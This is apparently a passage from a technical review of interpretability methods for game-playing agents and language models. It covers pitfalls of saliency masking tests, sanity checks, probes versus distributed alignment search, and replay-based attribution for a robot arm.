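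## Tests that can mislead, and attribution built from replayed episodes

A successful intervention can also mislead, because the edit may make a network do something it never does in ordinary play. A saliency map may score well or badly on an automatic check for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

### Masking scores depend on the mask

Researchers often score saliency maps by hiding parts of the screen. A deletion test covers the map's brightest regions first, and the agent's output should fall quickly if the map is accurate. An insertion test starts with everything covered and uncovers the brightest regions first, so the output should recover quickly. Almost every screen in either test is off-distribution. (Making the buzzsaws invisible in CoinRun avoided this, because many ordinary screens have none.)

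The result also depends on the colour of the cover. Suppose an agent's output is A + (1 − B), where A is the brightness of the ball and B is the brightness at a gap in the wall. The ball is white (A = 1) and the gap is black (B = 0), so the output is 2. A black cover over the ball lowers the output to 1, while a black cover over the gap changes nothing. With a white cover, only covering the gap lowers the output. The agent uses both the ball and the gap, but the black cover favours a map that highlights the ball, and the white cover favours one that highlights the gap.

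In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) ran insertion tests on DQN agents for four games, using 1,000 screens from each. They started from either a black screen or random pixels and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the screen. They measured the Q-value of the chosen action and its advantage over the others. The table shows some average scores for Ms. Pacman, where higher is better.

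| Map | Q-value, black | Q-value, random pixels | Advantage, black | Advantage, random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black squares over the screen | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Greydanus and colleagues' blur | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

SARFA had the best advantage score when the test used black covers and the worst when it used random pixels. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, a random map had the best advantage score when the test used random pixels. When Huber and colleagues made the first map with grey squares instead of black ones, its Q-value score for random pixels rose from 0.54 to 2.98, but its score for black covers fell to about the level of a random map. A good score may therefore mean only that the map and the test disturbed the screen in similar ways.

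This is a bigger problem when researchers also use masked screens to train the network that makes the maps. Zuo, Khan and colleagues, in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, trained a network called VisionMask to highlight pixels that lead a fixed agent to the same action when the background replaces everything else. They compared it with five other methods on masked frames from six environments. In Seaquest, VisionMask had an accuracy of 99.6%, compared with 44.6% for Greydanus and colleagues' maps. But the training rewarded VisionMask for almost exactly what this score measures. It could score well by finding any pixels that trigger the action, even ones the agent would not rely on when it sees the whole screen.

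### What weight-randomisation checks rule out

Another kind of test randomises the network's weights instead of changing the screen. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised the layers of image classifiers one after another, starting at the output, and redrew the maps each time. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could fit only by memorising the training images. If a map looks the same after either change, it can't be showing what the original network learned.

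Plain gradient maps changed substantially when the network was randomised, so they passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the image, gave almost the same map however much of the network was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

After several blocks of layers were randomised, integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the originals. The method roughly multiplies each pixel by a gradient. Black pixels have a value of zero, so on an image with a black background only the object can get a nonzero score, whatever the gradient is. The CoinRun maps multiply hidden activations by gradients in the same way, so if only the later layers were randomised, a channel that is active at the coin would still get a nonzero score there, perhaps with the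 wrong sign.

Huber and colleagues applied the weight test to their Atari agents. Most methods passed, but the blur maps changed little when they randomised the output layer. Replacing the blur with black circles made no real difference. Measuring the change for only the chosen action, instead of summing the squared changes over all actions, made the maps depend far more on the weights.

The sum ignores which action each change belongs to. If someone swaps the output weights for "left" and "right", the agent swaps its left and right moves, but the blur map stays the same. The map is still accurate, because the altered agent is sensitive to the same places, but it can't be used to explain why the agent goes left. So failing this check shows what a map cannot be used for, which is also how Adebayo and colleagues present it.

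Some failures come from the test's design. LIME, a method that scores whole segments of the screen, seemed to fail on one similarity measure because its segments have the same hard edges in every map. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the results depended on how the weights were randomised. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), even guided backpropagation passed a modified check with several objects in each image, where the network's task determined which object mattered.

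Passing the test also proves little. A program that used the network's weights as a seed for random noise would pass, because it would draw a completely different map after every change to the network. The maps of the Pong agents could also pass even if viewers misunderstood why the enemy's paddle was bright.

### Probes that predict without controlling

Tests on hidden states often start with a probe, but even a very accurate probe can point in a direction that the network doesn't use. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) explains why this happens with ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a straight-line prediction.

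Their argument uses principal components. Since these are uncorrelated, the fit can choose the weight for each one separately. If a component has variance σ² and covariance c with the fact to be predicted, its weight is

w = c / (σ² + λ/n)

where n is the number of samples and λ is the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Ordinary least squares has λ = 0. Even a component unrelated to the fact will have some covariance with it by chance, typically about σσ_f/√n, where σ_f is the standard deviation of the fact. Dividing by σ² gives a weight of about σ_f/(σ√n), which grows without limit as the component's variance shrinks.

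Suppose there are 10,000 samples and σ_f = 1. The network uses one direction, which has a correlation of 0.9 with the fact, and ignores another.

| | Direction the network uses | Direction it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 10 | 0.01 |
| Covariance with the fact | 9 | 0.0001 (by chance) |
| Weight with λ = 0 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Weight with λ/n = 1 | 0.089 | 0.0001 |

The unregularised probe still predicts well, because the ignored direction varies too little to affect the predictions much. But the probe's weights point almost entirely along that direction, so the smallest edit that raises its prediction by 1 moves the used direction by only 0.09. The used direction normally varies by about 10, so the network's output will hardly change.

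Emneby and colleagues tested this on two networks. In a small transformer that predicts symbols from a random process with three hidden states, the probe had to recover the probability of each state. In Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, it had to recover a person's year of birth. For comparison, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction by copying the value along it from one input's run to another's and rewarding the intended change in output. They chose the regularisation strength that made interventions work best.

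| Network | Method | Prediction error | Error after intervention | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Unregularised probe | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Regularised probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Unregularised probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Regularised probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
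| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

In Llama-2-7B, editing along the unregularised probe was no better than doing nothing. The probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on new names, which would have been a warning sign. In the small transformer, the unregularised probe still predicted new sequences about ten times better than the regularised one, but editing along it had almost no effect on the output.

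Chance covariance cannot explain the main result for the small transformer, because the researchers used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. They do not settle where the covariance comes from. Rounding errors may contribute, since one direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held over 90% of the probe's squared weight. Regularising a probe also does not guarantee that it finds a direction the network uses. The regularised probes did well partly because the researchers had selected them based on the effect of interventions.

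### Directions that work too well

DAS searches for an effect directly, which creates a different problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a network that copies its input x through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃ = x

The first unit varies but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the signal. If we run the network on an input of 1 and copy in the state for an input of 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out the third unit, the hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the variation in the first unit has switched on the second, which the network never uses, but the result looks the same as if the edit had replaced the signal.

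Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, using unfinished sentences in which two people, such as Mary and John, go somewhere together and John then gives something to the other person. The right name to finish the sentence is Mary, which has appeared only once. The edit was supposed to make the model prefer the wrong name. Editing along a direction that DAS found in one layer reduced the preference for the right name by 46.7%, whereas replacing the whole layer increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the 46.7% reduction shrank to 13.5%. At another place in the network, removing the corresponding part only lowered the effect from 140.7% to 127.5%, and they accept that direction as real.

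Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such effects as facts about how networks represent information. They also argue that the toy network's good direction, (0, 0, 1), fails the test. Removing the part with no effect on the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and editing along that direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. They call the GPT-2 evidence weak because the edits in that layer changed the model's answer at most 4.2% of the time.

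The counterexample depends on the length of the shortened direction. If we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' formula for an edit requires, the output is 5 again. But the bad direction also passes after rescaling, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this toy network. The GPT-2 comparison with the whole layer is more convincing because it does not depend on whether we rescale the direction.

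In *Whose Effect Is It?* (November 2026), Tanyel and Ayvaz propose making that comparison every time. They prove that if an experimenter splits a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part approximately add up to the effect of copying the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts push the output in the opposite direction. In the toy network, copying the whole state changes the output by 4. Copying only the most effective direction changes it by about 8.3, and copying the rest changes it by −4.3.

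DAS usually trains with a loss that keeps rewarding larger effects, so it tends to find such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested six small language models and found that the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed the loss to aim for the effect of copying the whole state. They recommend reporting both effects together, including when the experimenter copies a second region at the same time. If copying the whole state does nothing, the learned direction's effect is not evidence that the network uses that place. This comparison takes at most five extra runs for each pair of inputs.

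All these hidden-state experiments used transformers that predict text or symbols, not game-playing agents. The algebra also applies to agents, though the results for particular models may not. Most directions in a DQN agent's last hidden layer have no effect on its moves, so many are available for the kind of edit that Makelov and colleagues describe. Probes may also be less reliable for agents, because successive steps of a game are similar. If 10,000 recorded steps contain only as much information as 100 independent ones, the ignored direction in the example above gets a weight of about 10 by chance, instead of 1.

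The Sokoban probes did not have this problem in its extreme form, since editing along them changed the agent's route. The researchers also did not train them to produce large effects. The comparison with a whole-state copy is harder to apply to a recurrent agent, because a direction that has no effect on the next action may still affect a later one through the agent's memory.

### Later states and lingering memories

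Changing a single action in a game can change every later screen, whereas editing a text model's input leaves the rest of the text unchanged, at least until the model writes something. If a Pong agent's paddle is a few pixels lower than usual when it hits the ball, the ball leaves at a different angle, the enemy moves somewhere else, and soon the game has little in common with the original. A lower final score may then come from the original change or from an unfamiliar situation later in the game.

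Looking only at the next action avoids this but gives a different answer. An agent may make a wrong move when it briefly cannot see the ball, then recover and win the point. Or the next move may be unchanged while the agent's memory lacks something it needs fifty steps later.

Memory also makes repeated tests interfere with one another. Suppose an agent's memory keeps 90% of any disturbance from one step to the next, and a researcher disturbs it in the same way every ten steps. About 35% of each disturbance is left when the next one arrives. After several rounds, the total disturbance is about 54% larger than a single one. The researcher may then mistake the accumulated effect for the effect of the latest disturbance.

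Greydanus and colleagues avoided this in their maps by starting every blurred version from the same earlier memory. For longer tests, a researcher can save the game and the agent's memory, then restore both before each change. Running an unaltered copy from the same point, with the same random numbers, gives a baseline. But with a lasting change, such as hiding an object for a whole game, the memory may become unlike anything in training.

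### Why criteria rank explanations differently

Better controls will not make all tests agree, because some of them measure different things. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three common criteria. Let s(x) be the model's score for its chosen output on input x, and R the features that an explanation selects:

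sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

A low sufficiency score is good, because the selected features are enough by themselves. A high comprehensiveness score is good, because the output depends on them. The third criterion, infidelity, applies to explanations that give every feature a number, φ:

infidelity = average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

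Here I is a random change to the input, and a low score means the numbers predict how the output responds to it. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

In an invented example, a Pong agent moves up with a probability of 0.9 when it sees the full screen. One explanation selects the ball, and another selects the agent's own paddle.

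| Explanation | Probability with only this object visible | Probability with only this object hidden | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Own paddle | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The ball scores highest on sufficiency, and the agent's paddle scores highest on comprehensiveness. Hiding the ball does little harm because the enemy's paddle still shows the ball's height, while nothing else on the screen can replace the agent's own paddle. Both rankings are correct, but neither shows how the agent uses the ball or the paddle.

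Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response to each, and how to combine the results. They argue that the purpose of the explanation has to justify these choices. Their case study is about letters explaining why a bank refused credit, but the argument also applies to Huber and colleagues' scores. Someone who wants to know why an agent chose one move over another should measure the advantage, and someone who wants to know why its estimated return is high should measure the value.

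### Scoring inputs by replaying episodes

For an agent, the purpose may be to explain why a whole task succeeded. Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, published in September, built a method for this. They applied it to OpenVLA-OFT, a network that controls a robot arm from two camera views, the arm's sense of its own position and a written instruction. The tasks were 30 simulated ones from a collection called LIBERO. For each task they proceed as follows:

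1. They record one successful attempt and divide it into three to six phases where the arm's movements change.
2. They treat each input in each phase as a separate block, for example the wrist camera in phase 2. Five phases and four inputs give 20 blocks.
3. They replace all the blocks with uninformative versions, such as an average image or an empty instruction, and run the task from the start.
4. They restore the blocks one at a time in a random order, running the whole task again after each one and recording whether it succeeds.
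5. They repeat this for 128 random orders. A block's score is the average change in success when they restore it.

The score is an estimate of the Shapley value. Averaging over orders matters when two inputs can replace each other. If the arm succeeds with either camera alone, removing one camera at a time has no effect, so both would score zero, while this method gives each a share of the credit.

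The robot acts on what its cameras show after the change, not on a recording of the original attempt, so the score includes the later consequences of early mistakes. With 20 blocks, one task requires 128 × 21 = 2,688 attempts, while testing every possible combination would require over a million. All 30 tasks require about 78,000 attempts, and Kim and Park did this with four kinds of replacement.

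In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed from one phase to the next. For example, when the instruction specified the goal, language mattered most early on, and the wrist camera and arm position mattered more later. To test the rankings, Kim and Park removed or kept up to five of the top-ranked blocks and ran the tasks again.

| Ranking method | Loss of success when top blocks are removed | Success regained when only top blocks are kept |
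|---|---|---|
| Replayed episodes, all phases together | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Replayed episodes, each phase separately | 0.796 | 0.082 |
| Removing one block at a time | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Change in the next action only | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random order | 0.278 | 0.005 |

Replaying whole episodes was clearly better than looking at the next action, but its advantage over scoring each phase separately was too small to be certain. The low numbers in the last column mean that a few blocks are rarely enough to complete a task.

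These tests used the same average images and empty instructions as the scores, so they share the weakness of other masking tests. The four kinds of replacement gave fairly similar rankings, though, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.82. Later blocks became 3.3 times as valuable when an earlier block was missing, but this partly follows from how Kim and Park selected the pairs. They chose blocks that appeared to substitute for each other, which is nearly the same as choosing blocks that would show this effect.

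They also compared the arm's path with its success. Among the pairs they classed as substitutes, in 62.5% of cases the later input helped to rescue the task without bringing the arm back to its original path. A researcher who judged recovery by the path alone would have missed these cases. The method assigns credit only to inputs, so it can show that the wrist camera mattered in phase 2 but not which features of the image the network used.

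### Testing sentences about an agent

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (May 2026), Kim, Mun and colleagues test explanations written in words. Their benchmark uses Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. They trained three agents with different rewards: one for finding diamonds, one for collecting items, and one with a penalty for attacking monsters. The benchmark has 41 questions about particular situations, such as why an agent made a pickaxe instead of a sword.

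General knowledge of the game is not enough to answer these questions, because two agents may make the same move for different reasons. To score an answer, the researchers use a language model to derive five predictions from it. Each prediction pairs a change to the game state with the action the agent should then take. The researchers make each change, run the agent and count how many predictions are right.

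Their own system, FAX, applies the same idea while writing an explanation. A language model drafts the explanation using SHAP and other tools, then splits it into separate claims. If the draft attributes a move to the agent's interest in iron, the system can remove the iron and check whether the agent still makes that move. It keeps claims that pass these tests, removes or rewrites those that fail, and leaves out or qualifies the rest.

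| Method | Correct predictions | Rated informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output from the explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Language model with tools, no testing | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus general reflection on the draft | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 |

Reflection, a control that added a second draft without experiments, hardly helped. Starting from the same drafts, FAX beat reflection in 34 of the 41 situations. FAX used about 38,700 tokens (short pieces of text) per question, compared with 14,900 for the version without testing and 6,000 for a simpler system with tools.

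The tests for each explanation come from the explanation itself, so a modest claim may be easier to confirm than an ambitious one, and a score of 0.46 does not mean that 46% of the statements were true. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the tests can differ in difficulty. FAX tests its claims by editing states, as the benchmark does, and an explanation that only reports the results of a few edits could score well. The evaluation did not compare FAX with a system that runs the agent equally often but without specific claims to test, and it had no human participants.

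The benchmark also checks only the agent's next action after each edit. This works well for a claim like "it will attack if a zombie is next to it". It is a weaker test of the questions about plans, because an agent could make the predicted first move and then do something different.
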